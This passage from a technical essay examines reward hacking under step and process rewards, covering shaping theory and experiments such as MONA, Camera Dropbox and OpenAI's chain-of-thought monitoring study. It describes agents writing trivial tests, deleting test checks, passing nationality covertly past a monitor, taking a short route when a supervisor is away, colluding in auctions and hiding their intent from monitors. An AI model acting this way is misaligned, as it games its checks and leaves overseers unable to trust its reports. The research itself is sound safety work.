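The theorem is about which policies are best, but real training usually stops before it finds the best one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates. Shaping therefore works like a different starting point. Depending on the potential, it might keep a policy away from a hack for the length of a training run or lead it there sooner.

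Language-model training also matches the theorem's assumptions only loosely. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool-using agent for changes in a potential, but applies that reward to whole trajectories after GRPO's normalisation. *TACO* therefore calls the theorem a "soundness argument" for its method and doesn't claim a guarantee.

### A dilemma, and how far it goes

A hack that is best under the outcome reward stays best if the added step rewards can't change which policy is best. A developer who wants to remove the hack therefore needs step rewards that can change this, but the policy may find a way to exploit them.

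Several papers give evidence for that last risk. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of an episode. In *Stop Summation* (2025), training on the plain sum of a PRM's scores collapsed almost immediately. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that when a language model designs step rewards that lack the potential form, its mistakes can change the optimal policy.

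The "may" in the dilemma matters, because the shaping theorem doesn't rule out a scorer whose step scores, added up, rank whole strategies by their true quality. With enough weight on those scores, honest work would earn the most reward and there would be nothing to exploit. But the theorem does imply that the step rewards would have to outweigh the outcome reward, so the developer would have to trust the scorer more than the outcome measure wherever the two rank strategies differently.

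Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any step reward without the potential form, there is some environment in which adding it can lead to worse policies, though this need not be the developer's environment. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has harmless step rewards that lack the form they study.

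A scorer can also be correct in a weaker sense, by giving each step the score it deserves on its own. Most work on PRMs aims for this. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou) proposes replacing neural judges of reasoning steps with verifiable process rewards, which should make the scorer harder to fool. But even flawless checks of single steps would approve the coding agent's easy tests, so the dilemma would return.

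Myopic optimisation avoids the cancellation, which requires an agent that maximises the whole sum. Under myopic training, only the top row of the table affects the test-writing step, and honest tests score higher there, 0.4 to −0.3.

### How accurate the combined reward would have to be

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy for the true reward. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

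$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under each reward. In other words, somewhere the two rewards disagree about which policy is better. If they never do, they are unhackable, and an improvement on the proxy can never make the true return worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives one point for each. The robot might skip the most valuable room, but the proxy never strictly prefers a worse set of rooms to a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy does prefer a worse set, because the attic and bedroom together earn two points but are worth only 2.5, while the kitchen earns one. A scorer that gives one point per acceptable step can go wrong in the same way when one step matters more than several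 others combined.

The robot either cleans a room or doesn't. When policies can also act at random, there are almost no unhackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all small variations on some policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid this result.

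The proof is simplest when policies can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide whether to follow the best policy or the worst. Suppose some other policy is worth as much as a coin toss with a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward, and one with an 80% chance under the proxy. A toss with a 70% chance is then better than this policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case both rewards rank policies identically.

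By this standard, a combined reward $\lambda S + O$ is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the ground truth does. Step rewards that fix one known hack are far from meeting this condition.

The standard is probably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues say. It counts disagreements about policies that training would never reach, and they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that you can't judge whether the final policy is good just from knowing that a pair is hackable. For a finite list of policies, there is also nearly always a useful unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof of that result needs an extra condition, but the condition excludes only degenerate cases.

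Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares with the original. Under this definition, a proxy counts as hackable only if it correlates with the true reward for some reference policy and the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The coding agent's combined reward could count as hackable under this definition too. If the reference agent writes honest tests and serious programs, its true quality is 0.6, while the policy that maximises the combined reward has a true quality of 0.2.

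### Step rewards made out of outcomes

To correct the outcome measure, step scores must contain information that it lacks. Many PRMs learn from outcomes, and recent theory is fairly clear about what these PRMs can add.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether learning from outcomes takes much more data than learning from step rewards. In their set-up, a fixed policy has already collected $n$ episodes of $H$ steps. With process supervision the learner sees the true reward for each step, and with outcome supervision it sees only the total. They have the learner fit a model $\hat r$ of the step rewards, choosing the one whose sums best match the observed totals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated return of any policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

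$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, which must include the true one. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than the policy that collected the data. The error shrinks as $n$ grows, so totals are enough, and the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

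This works because many episodes pass through the same state, with different beginnings and endings. A model could overrate one step and underrate the next by the same amount and still get an episode's total right, but the errors can't cancel in every combination.

Language models often don't have this advantage. When each action adds a token to the text, two different beginnings never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then essentially becomes a measure of whole-trajectory coverage, which can be exponentially larger. Step rewards can also save a lot of data within the limits of the theorem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts the saving at about 6.7 times for chains of 20 steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that when a learner has to explore for itself, some two-step problems need exponentially more samples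 with outcome feedback than with step feedback as the number of reward parameters grows.

For reward hacking, the theorem's most important assumption is that the outcome is the sum of the *true* step rewards, so an outcome hack can't exist in this setting. The theorem is about how much data a learner needs, and it gives no reason to think that outcome supervision is as safe as process supervision. If the outcome rewards come from a flawed measure, the step rewards fitted to them will reproduce the flaw.

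The same paper has a second result, about step rewards from rollouts. Let $Q^\mu(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy $\mu$, and let $V^\mu(s)$ be the expected return from following $\mu$ straight away. The *advantage* is the difference,

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s),$$

or how much better the action is than what $\mu$ would usually do. Jia and colleagues prove that if advantages serve as the step rewards, the expected return of any policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$. The subtracted term is the same for every $\pi$, so the best policy doesn't change.

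This is potential-based shaping again. $Q^\mu$ is the step's own reward plus the expected value of the next state, so the advantage is the original reward plus a shaping term with $V^\mu$ as the potential. The hacks come along with everything else. If a developer adds these advantages to the outcome reward with weight $\lambda$, the expected combined return is

$$(1+\lambda)\,J(\pi) - \lambda J(\mu),$$

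where $J$ is the expected outcome reward. The easy tests led by 0.4 before, and now they lead by $0.4(1+\lambda)$. More weight on the "process" makes the hack more attractive.

Many developers use $Q^\mu$ itself as the step reward. Math-Shepherd's soft label, for example, estimates $Q^\mu$ with the completer as $\mu$. Jia and colleagues show that using $Q^\mu$ this way can change which policy is best, and they give an example with two routes. Route B ends in a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and route C ends in a choice between 2/3 and 1/2. The policy $\mu$ always makes the worse final choice, so $Q^\mu$ for the first step is 0 on route B and 1/2 on route C. The table shows the totals for a learner that makes the better final choice.

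| | True return | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Route C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The sum of $Q^\mu$ favours route C because it counts the expected reward at the first step and then the reward itself at the second. These step rewards can therefore change which policy is best, but not by detecting hacks. For the coding agent, they make the problem worse. If programs written after honest tests pass 60% of those tests, and programs written after easy tests pass all of them, rollouts give the easy tests the higher score.

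Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with only an outcome reward is equivalent to training on step rewards. When several sampled answers share an opening, that opening gets the average outcome of those answers. For example, if three answers begin the same way and two of them succeed, the shared opening earns 2/3. These step rewards contain no information beyond the outcomes.

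### Protecting the outcome reward from the step scorer

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two shaping methods to PRMs to keep step scores from changing which answers are best. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts an answer's average step score from each of its step scores, so the scores add up to zero. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) adjusts the scores only where they would otherwise change which answers are best.

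Suppose a correct answer has step scores totalling 3 and an outcome reward of 1, while a long, plausible, wrong answer has step scores totalling 6 and an outcome reward of 0. The wrong answer then has the higher total reward, 6 compared with 4. GRM changes the totals to 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the correct one. ADOPS lowers the wrong answer's total to just under 4. It also raises the total of any correct answer with lower step scores to 4, so that all correct answers tie.

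Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on about 84,000 existing reasoning trajectories from the VersaPRM dataset, in which each line is labelled 1 or −1. With the unadjusted sum of step labels and outcome, 3.2% of the trajectories were wrong answers with the highest return for their question. Another 44.8% were correct answers with less than the highest return, though some of these may have ranked below another correct answer. Both methods reduced both figures to zero. They didn't train a model, so the test shows that the incentives disappear in this dataset but not how a policy would respond.

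The guarantee rules out hacking that raises the PRM's score while lowering the outcome reward. It assumes that the outcome reward is the real goal, which is reasonable for a maths problem with a known answer. If the outcome measure has a flaw, the guarantee also preserves the incentive to exploit it.

Suppose the coding agent gets an outcome reward of 1 if its program passes all its own tests and 0 otherwise. An honest run and an easy-test run both pass, and a checker that can tell them apart gives them step scores totalling 3 and 1. Their total rewards are then 4 and 2, but ADOPS raises the easy-test run to 4, so they tie. If the honest program fails a single test, its unadjusted total is still higher, at 3 against 2. But the easy-test run is now the only one that passes, so ADOPS lowers the honest run to just under 2, and the hack gets the higher reward.

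## Experiments in which every step passes and the whole is a hack

A made-up numerical example can show that a hidden hack would earn more reward, but not that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does in three environments, each with a flaw they had deliberately put in the reward. They trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, which splits each episode into single steps before the update. They gave both methods the same supervision, so if only the ordinary agents learned to hack, the likely cause was reward passing back from later steps to earlier ones.

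### Easy tests and thin programs

The policy in the coding task was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. It trained on 649 short Python problems, and the researchers kept another 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program.

A frozen copy of the same model graded the tests one at a time. A test earned 1 point if its input was allowed and its expected output was right, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores made up most of the test-writing reward. The program then earned a reward equal to the fraction of the agent's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The ground truth was a separate set of ten to twenty tests per problem, which the agent never saw.

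Gemini 1.5 Flash was already too good at such problems for training to improve it, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" whose task was to write an incorrect solution. This choice is awkward because a wrong program that passes trivial tests more or less satisfies the prompt. But both agents got the same prompt, and only the one given ordinary training learned the hack. Farquhar and colleagues also report that without this prompt, ordinary training still leads to the hack and MONA still doesn't. In that case, the MONA agent has nothing new to learn.

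The experiment included ten runs of each method. The ordinary agent finished with a higher return than the MONA agent, but its programs did much worse on the held-out tests. Both agents tried easy tests during training, so lack of exposure to the hack doesn't explain why the MONA agent didn't learn it.

The transcripts show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing fairly sensible programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and the empty string. The MONA agent also included whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. Both agents got some of the expected outputs wrong.

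After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was hacking openly. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and expected output, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it usually repeated one test ten times and wrote a program that returned a constant. The MONA agent solved the sorting problem by calling Python's built-in sort function.

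The honest program would have passed those ten tests too. Its only disadvantage was that `return sorted(A)` is eight characters longer than `return A`, which made its length penalty 0.016 larger. The difference would be larger on harder problems, since typical programs lost between 0.2 and 1.0 to the length penalty. Easy tests in this environment therefore made passing easier and let very short programs pass. Farquhar and colleagues think the length penalty made the hack particularly strong.

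The same penalty discouraged a different hack. Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent sometimes wrote a long chain of "if" statements that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA does not prevent this hack because it takes only a single step, but the programs were too long for it to be worthwhile under the final reward. The penalty thus made one hack less rewarding and another more rewarding, which is easy to do by accident in a real training run as well.

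Of the three environments, this one comes closest to a hack in which every step deserves its score, because ten copies of a correct test are all correct. But even a simple check for duplicates would have exposed the hack.

A model can also learn to write easy tests when it earns no reward for programs passing them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained two language models, one to write tests and one to write programs. In one version, the test writer earned reward only for valid tests, and it still converged on trivial ones. A likely reason is that the right output is easier to predict for a simple input, so easy tests are more often correct.

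Farquhar's grader gave the MONA agent the same incentive to write easy tests, but the agent kept writing reasonable ones throughout training. A longer run might have ended differently. Easy tests alone are therefore weak evidence of a multi-step hack, and the comparison between the two training methods is stronger.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a single model writing both the program and the tests would collude with itself if it could see the program while writing the tests. They hid the program in their single-model baseline to prevent this, and didn't measure what happens when the model can see it. Hiding the program is probably not enough, because Farquhar's agent learned to collude even though it wrote its tests before any program existed. The *Code-A1* baseline had a further protection, because its test writer also earned reward for tests that programs failed.

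### Loan decisions

The second environment gives the agent a reason to use information it is supposed to leave out. The researchers generated loan applications and marked each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if not. They then flipped 30% of these labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore agrees with the label 70% of the time, while nationality always does.

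The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarises the application, then decides whether to accept or reject it after seeing only that summary. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The designers want the agent to rely on cash flow, which can give an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, but an agent that knows the nationality can get 1.

A frozen copy of the model monitors the summary. It rates references to nationality from 0 to 10, with low ratings for faint allusions and the top rating for a summary that uses nationality as a reason. The agent's reward falls by a tenth of the rating, up to a maximum of 1. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a monitor that would catch indirect hints as well as plain statements.

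In five runs of each method, the monitor's penalty ended near zero (below 0.002) for both agents. The MONA agent's decisions earned about 0.4. The ordinary agent's earned clearly more, and Farquhar and colleagues describe its score as near-perfect, which should be impossible without information about nationality.

To check that nationality was responsible, the researchers swapped it in each application and left everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. Information about nationality had survived in the ordinary agent's summaries, in a form that the agent could use and the monitor didn't flag.

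This makes the loan result a case of hidden reasoning, unlike the easy tests in the coding task.

### The sign flip

An accident showed that the penalty did not cause the hiding in the loan result, at least in this environment. The obvious explanation had been that the agent profits from using nationality but loses reward for mentioning it, so it learns to use nationality without mentioning it.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally gave the monitoring reward the wrong sign, so the agent gained reward for references to nationality. The table shows the best return for each of three strategies, assuming that only the sign was wrong and that an open statement gets the monitor's top rating.

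| Strategy | Return with the penalty | Return with the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Leave nationality out and decide by cash flow | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pass nationality on covertly | 1 | 1 |
| State nationality openly as a reason | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

With the sign flipped, openly mentioning the applicant's nationality would have earned twice the return of the covert strategy, and it would also have been the simplest way to get the decision right. The result was still qualitatively the same. The ordinary agent didn't mention nationality, and the information still reached the decision covertly.

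So the penalty wasn't needed to produce the hiding. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, which shaped what it tried. If the agent almost never wrote that an applicant was Welsh and should therefore get the loan, it almost never received the reward for doing so. Small differences between the summaries for Welsh and English applicants existed from the start, so training could strengthen them.

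A separate experiment supports this reading. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a one-step version of the loan task in which Qwen-2.5-7B writes its reasoning and recommendation in a single answer. The reward depended on the format and on whether the recommendation was correct, which meant approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. No monitor judged the reasoning.

After training, the recommendations followed nationality in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. Nationality never appeared as a factor in the reasoning. The reasoning contained the word "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9% of answers, compared with 42.8% before training, but usually only when repeating the applicant's details.

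However, the written reasoning did influence the model's recommendations. The researchers took 1,200 answers whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and had the model choose again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Most of the effect of nationality therefore passed through reasoning that didn't mention it.

The experiments also covered other attributes, such as education, occupation and income. After training, the model tended to cite an attribute more often if openly using it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong answers. The changes were small, and it is difficult to judge whether a piece of reasoning really uses an attribute, but the pattern fits what we would expect if training mostly amplifies existing habits. These are preliminary results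 from one chat model, and chat models may already have learned not to cite nationality or gender as grounds for a decision.

MONA wouldn't help in this version, because the reasoning and the recommendation belong to the same step.

The sign flip is also limited as evidence, because it was an accident in one experiment and the published comparison is qualitative. It shows that hiding can happen without a penalty, but not whether a penalty can cause hiding in a model that is open at first. Experiments that reward reasoning for looking acceptable test that more directly.

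The result changes the role of the step reward in the incentive argument, because the monitor had very little effect either way, even though the original runs look like a contest between it and the agent. The reward for the decision, carried back to the previous step, made the summaries informative. A developer who noticed the problem and removed the penalty would still have had an agent that decided by nationality and didn't mention it.

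### Did the hack need both steps?

A biased summary could push any reader towards the right decision, in which case only the summary has to change. Alternatively, the agent might learn both to write summaries in a certain way and how to read them. Only this second case is strictly a multi-step hack, because it needs both steps together.

To tell them apart, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model and let it make the decisions. They compared its reward with the agent's own:

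$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}.$$

If the advantage is close to zero, an untrained reader does about as well as the agent, so the agent's performance comes entirely from the summary. A larger advantage means the agent has learned something about making the decision.

Under ordinary training, the advantage started low and rose gradually. The agent first found a hack that needed little coordination, which was to write summaries that swayed the untrained model. Later it found a better hack, in which its own decisions improved while the untrained model's got worse. By then the agent could get more out of its summaries than an outsider could, which is good evidence that the two steps were coordinated.

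The final value alone would not have shown this, because the MONA agent also had an advantage of about 50%, for an innocent reason. It wrote neutral summaries and learned to judge cash flow in the second step better than the frozen model did. If the MONA agent's reward was about 0.4, the frozen model earned about 0.2 from the same summaries, which corresponds to 60% correct decisions.

The ordinary agent's advantage ended near that of the MONA agent, and its reward was close to 1, so by the same rough calculation the frozen model would have earned around 0.5. That means about 75% correct decisions, slightly more than cash flow alone allows, so an outsider could probably read part of even the coordinated code.

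MONA blocks both the early hack and the later one, although the early one requires changing only the summary. Both hacks pay off after the decision, and MONA does not credit that later reward to the summary. The protection therefore depends on the step at which the reward arrives, and the number of steps that have to change matters less than the term "multi-step" suggests.

### Blocking the camera

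The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for every box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

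The second box adds 1 to the return. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the extra moves can never reduce it by more than 0.5. The hack therefore increases the return whenever the agent has time to complete it.

Farquhar and colleagues trained neural-network agents here with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged ten trials per method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data they released:

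| | Hack | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm what the original runs produced. They don't come from a new full-length training run.

This contrast is the sharpest of the three, but it provides the least evidence about undetectable hacks. The researchers first computed the best policy under a reward that subtracts a point for every box after the first, then used that policy's expected future reward as the overseer's approval. The approval was therefore based on knowledge of what good behaviour looked like, which a real overseer doesn't have when facing a strategy that nobody understands.

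Heath describes the ordinary agent as optimising the environment's own reward, so the table may partly reflect the approval that MONA adds. A second set of runs better separates the effect of approval from the effect of looking further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues solved the gridworld by exact calculation and varied how many moves ahead the optimisation looked, with the approval available throughout. The hack never appeared when the optimisation looked one move ahead, and it became more common as the optimisation looked further. In a version where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, the hack appeared only at longer horizons.

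One set of PPO runs started from a policy that always hacked. MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it needed when starting from scratch. Because the agent was already hacking, MONA can't have succeeded just by steering it away from discovering the hack, which is one way a training method can reduce hacking.

The same recovery shouldn't be expected in the coding task, where the grader doesn't favour thorough tests over easy ones.

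### Two steps, planted flaws and an old model

The experiments show that a language-model agent can satisfy its step rewards almost perfectly and still learn a strategy that those rewards were supposed to prevent. The comparison is well controlled in the two language-model tasks, where one change to the training removes the hack. The experiments don't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary training.

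Farquhar and colleagues chose the flaws. They told the grader to ignore coverage, made nationality a perfect predictor and placed the camera where a box could block it. They say they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make the hacking visible and get it to appear with simple training. In early versions of the coding task, the model tried to hack so rarely that both methods produced honest policies. Someone who built a coding environment without this aim might have seen no hacking.

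The flaws are still realistic, because developers rely on tests that a model has helped to write, and real data contains predictors that a system ought not to use. Building flaws by hand is also the only practical way to know the ground truth in advance. But these flaws were easy to find. The agent could repeat one test, and all it had to pass on about each applicant was which of two nationalities they had.

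The language-model episodes had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues say that longer training episodes were feasible, but that they couldn't design environments in which hacking over a longer episode would be easy to see. With two steps, the payoff comes right after the opening move, so credit has to pass back only once. In a hundred-step episode, an agent might need far more attempts to connect the two, but it would also have far more opportunities to prepare a hack, and an overseer would find the whole episode harder to follow. The two-step results don't show which of these effects is larger.

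A fourth environment, with much longer episodes, gave no clear result. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit for every auction and earned the difference between its limit and the price when it won. Each had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents under ordinary training to take turns, letting the one with the higher limit win for a penny. They expected MONA agents, which learned from one auction at a time, to bid up to their limits.

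The MONA agents bid up to their limits, as expected. The ordinary agents tried many forms of collusion. Some announced their limits, some hinted that they wouldn't push hard that round, and some used the size of their opening bid to signal a high or low limit. Their rewards jumped when this worked, but the collusion never became stable, and they also ended up bidding to their limits.

The agents found a high-reward strategy spanning many steps and received the reward for it, but failed to keep using it. The researchers blame the learning set-up, in which two agents were changing at once and episodes were long, and they may be right. Even so, the result shows that ordinary training doesn't always preserve a hack once agents have found it. The two-step tasks, where it did so reliably, may exaggerate how easily this happens.

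The effect of the model's age is harder to judge. A current model could find subtler hacks than Gemini 1.5 Flash did, and would need no prompt to make it a poor programmer before training. It would also start with different habits, and the sign flip shows how much those can matter. Some newer models might never try the easy tests, while others might write them from the start of training.

Newer work uses longer episodes and a different design. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of older gridworlds to text and let language models act in them for up to 50 steps. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward and used a second, hidden reward to measure how well the models did what the designers wanted. The models scored near the bottom on both rewards before training, and the gap between the two appeared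 during training.

In one of the gridworlds, Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models stepped onto one arrow, stepped back and repeated this until the episode ended. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, where completing laps would have earned about 50. Stepping back is worthwhile only because the next step forward earns reward, so the loop depends on later reward.

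Another gridworld, Absent Supervisor, has a short route that reduces the agent's reward only while a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid it at all times. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, because it took the short route when the supervisor was away.

Çağatan and Zhao then replaced GRPO with GiGPO, a variant that compares individual actions taken from the same state. The agents in Absent Supervisor still converged on the short route. This fits the theory of outcome-based step rewards, since GiGPO divides the same visible reward more finely without adding a separate assessment of each step. A further reason, according to Çağatan and Zhao, is that the models went for the nearest reward so quickly that they never tried the safe policy, so the finer comparison had no better behaviour to pick out.

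These experiments show that a gap between visible and intended reward can grow over episodes much longer than two steps. They don't test step approval as a safeguard, because no overseer judged the individual steps and no agent was trained myopically. The prompts also gave the agent the grid and the available actions but not the aim of the task, so part of the gap may come from the agent not knowing the aim. Telling an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race raised its hidden reward from about −9 to 22, which is still less than half of the best possible score.

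## Experiments that reward reasoning for looking acceptable

The loan experiment couldn't show whether a penalty makes an initially open model start hiding its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained one coding agent without a penalty, and it described its cheating plainly. They trained another with a penalty for such descriptions.

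### Editable tests and a monitor that reads only the reasoning

In each task, the agent received a small codebase with some failing unit tests and earned reward if every test passed at the end. The tasks came from the set that OpenAI used to train its frontier models, though the agent was a weaker model. The prompt told the agent not to change the tests or the testing framework, but the researchers left both editable.

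This gave them a simple ground truth for cheating. They counted a solution as cheating if the codebase passed all the tests as the agent had left them, but failed at least one after the researchers undid the agent's changes to the tests. The measure misses other tricks, such as writing the expected answers into the program, so it gives only a lower bound on cheating.

With test results as the only reward, the agent soon learned that changing the tests was easier than fixing the code, and it cheated more and more. The monitor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, prompted to look for signs of hacking. It read the agent's chain of thought but not its actions. Halfway through training, the monitor flagged almost all of the cheating. Its recall had risen because the agent had become more open about its plans, not because anyone had improved the monitor.

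The researchers changed the other agent's reward so that a solution had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The table shows what each kind of attempt earns if success counts as 1 and the monitor flags every stated plan to cheat and nothing else.

| Attempt | Reward for tests only | Reward for tests and a silent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | 1 | 1 |
| Cheating, with the plan stated | 1 | 0 |
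| Cheating, with the plan unstated | 1 | 1 |
| Failed fix | 0 | 0 |

A detected hack earns nothing here, so a low weight $\lambda$ on the overseer's score can't explain the results.

Throughout training, the penalised agent wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the unpenalised one. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. Baker and colleagues call this *obfuscated reward hacking*, meaning that the agent keeps hacking but its written reasoning no longer reveals the intent. A developer seeing only the test results and the monitor's alarms would have had almost no sign that this agent was cheating.

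OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of the research, gives an example from each agent. The unpenalised agent writes that it can skip all the tests by adding a function to a configuration file, and then adds it. The penalised agent is working on a counter that should be zero at a certain point. It writes at length about where the code might be increasing the counter, and proposes a fix "or test adapted to behavior". It then deletes the check from the test.

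Most of that passage reads like ordinary debugging, and none of it is encoded, though a careful reader might have noticed the last few words. The agent seems to have learned to leave out all or nearly all mention of its intent, which is much simpler than inventing a secret language.

### Using the monitor as a filter instead

A developer can train an agent on test results alone and use a monitor afterwards to reject suspicious solutions, rather than training against the monitor. Baker and colleagues compared the two approaches by sampling up to 32 solutions from each agent, stopping when the monitor accepted one.

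Early in training, the penalised agent delivered more genuine solutions than the unpenalised agent, and its accepted solutions were no more likely to be cheats. About 25% of the way through training, the share of cheats among the penalised agent's accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised agent's share stayed at the same low level.

The unpenalised agent, by contrast, openly cheated so often that by the middle of training it frequently failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts. Failed attempts use a lot of compute, but a developer who sees 32 rejections at least knows that something is wrong, which they wouldn't learn from a cheat that was accepted.

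Filtering attempts with a monitor has a different effect from training against it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 attempts are genuine solutions and 50 are cheats, of which the monitor misses one. The filter then accepts one cheat for every ten genuine solutions, however many attempts the developer samples. Training against the monitor can shift that ratio towards whichever is easier for the model to produce, which in a hard coding task may well be the undetected cheat.

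Stopping at the 25% mark would have kept most of the benefit. Baker and colleagues could find that point only because they had a ground truth to compare with the monitor. They warn that developers may lack a ground truth in more varied or complex tasks, and then couldn't tell when an agent starts to hide its intent. OpenAI advised against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. If users need to see reasoning that follows the company's policies, a separate model can write a summary.

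### How this differs from scoring steps for correctness

Baker and colleagues describe their penalty as a form of process supervision because it gives feedback on the model's intermediate reasoning as well as on the result. They say their finding complicates the usual view that process supervision, which Ought had called "safety by construction", makes a system safer and easier to interpret. They suggest keeping some outcome-based supervision so that models can reason freely, or perhaps supervising only part of the chain of thought.

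The penalty is an unusual kind of process supervision, though. The monitor gives one verdict on the whole text, whereas a PRM scores each step. The monitor also checks for bad intent, which an agent can avoid showing by leaving a sentence out, but to satisfy a scorer that checks correctness, the agent has to write correct steps.

Suppose the agent writes, "The tests only check this one function, so returning True would pass them." This may be true, but Baker's monitor should flag it, and the penalty would train the agent not to write it. A scorer that checked only truth would approve of it, so the agent would have no reason to hide the plan or to drop it. If the scorer also assessed whether the step was reasonable, as the labellers of PRM800K did, it might mark the sentence down, and the agent would again gain by leaving it out.

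The experiment's design also made hiding easy. The monitor had no access to the agent's actions, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple could succeed only for that reason. An overseer that read the edits would have found the deleted check. Baker and colleagues left the actions out deliberately, to study pressure on the reasoning by itself, and included them in what their monitor read during live frontier training runs.

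More complicated hacks may also be harder to hide, because the agent may have to work them out in writing. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models get better at solving problems without written reasoning. Their experiment therefore shows that a penalty can remove evidence of hacking from the agent's written reasoning, but not that the same agent could deceive an overseer with access to everything.

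### The same pattern in open models

Later work reproduced the result outside OpenAI. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) did so in two settings, one where an honest solution was possible and one where hacking was the only way to earn reward. The sequence of events is easier to follow in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026).

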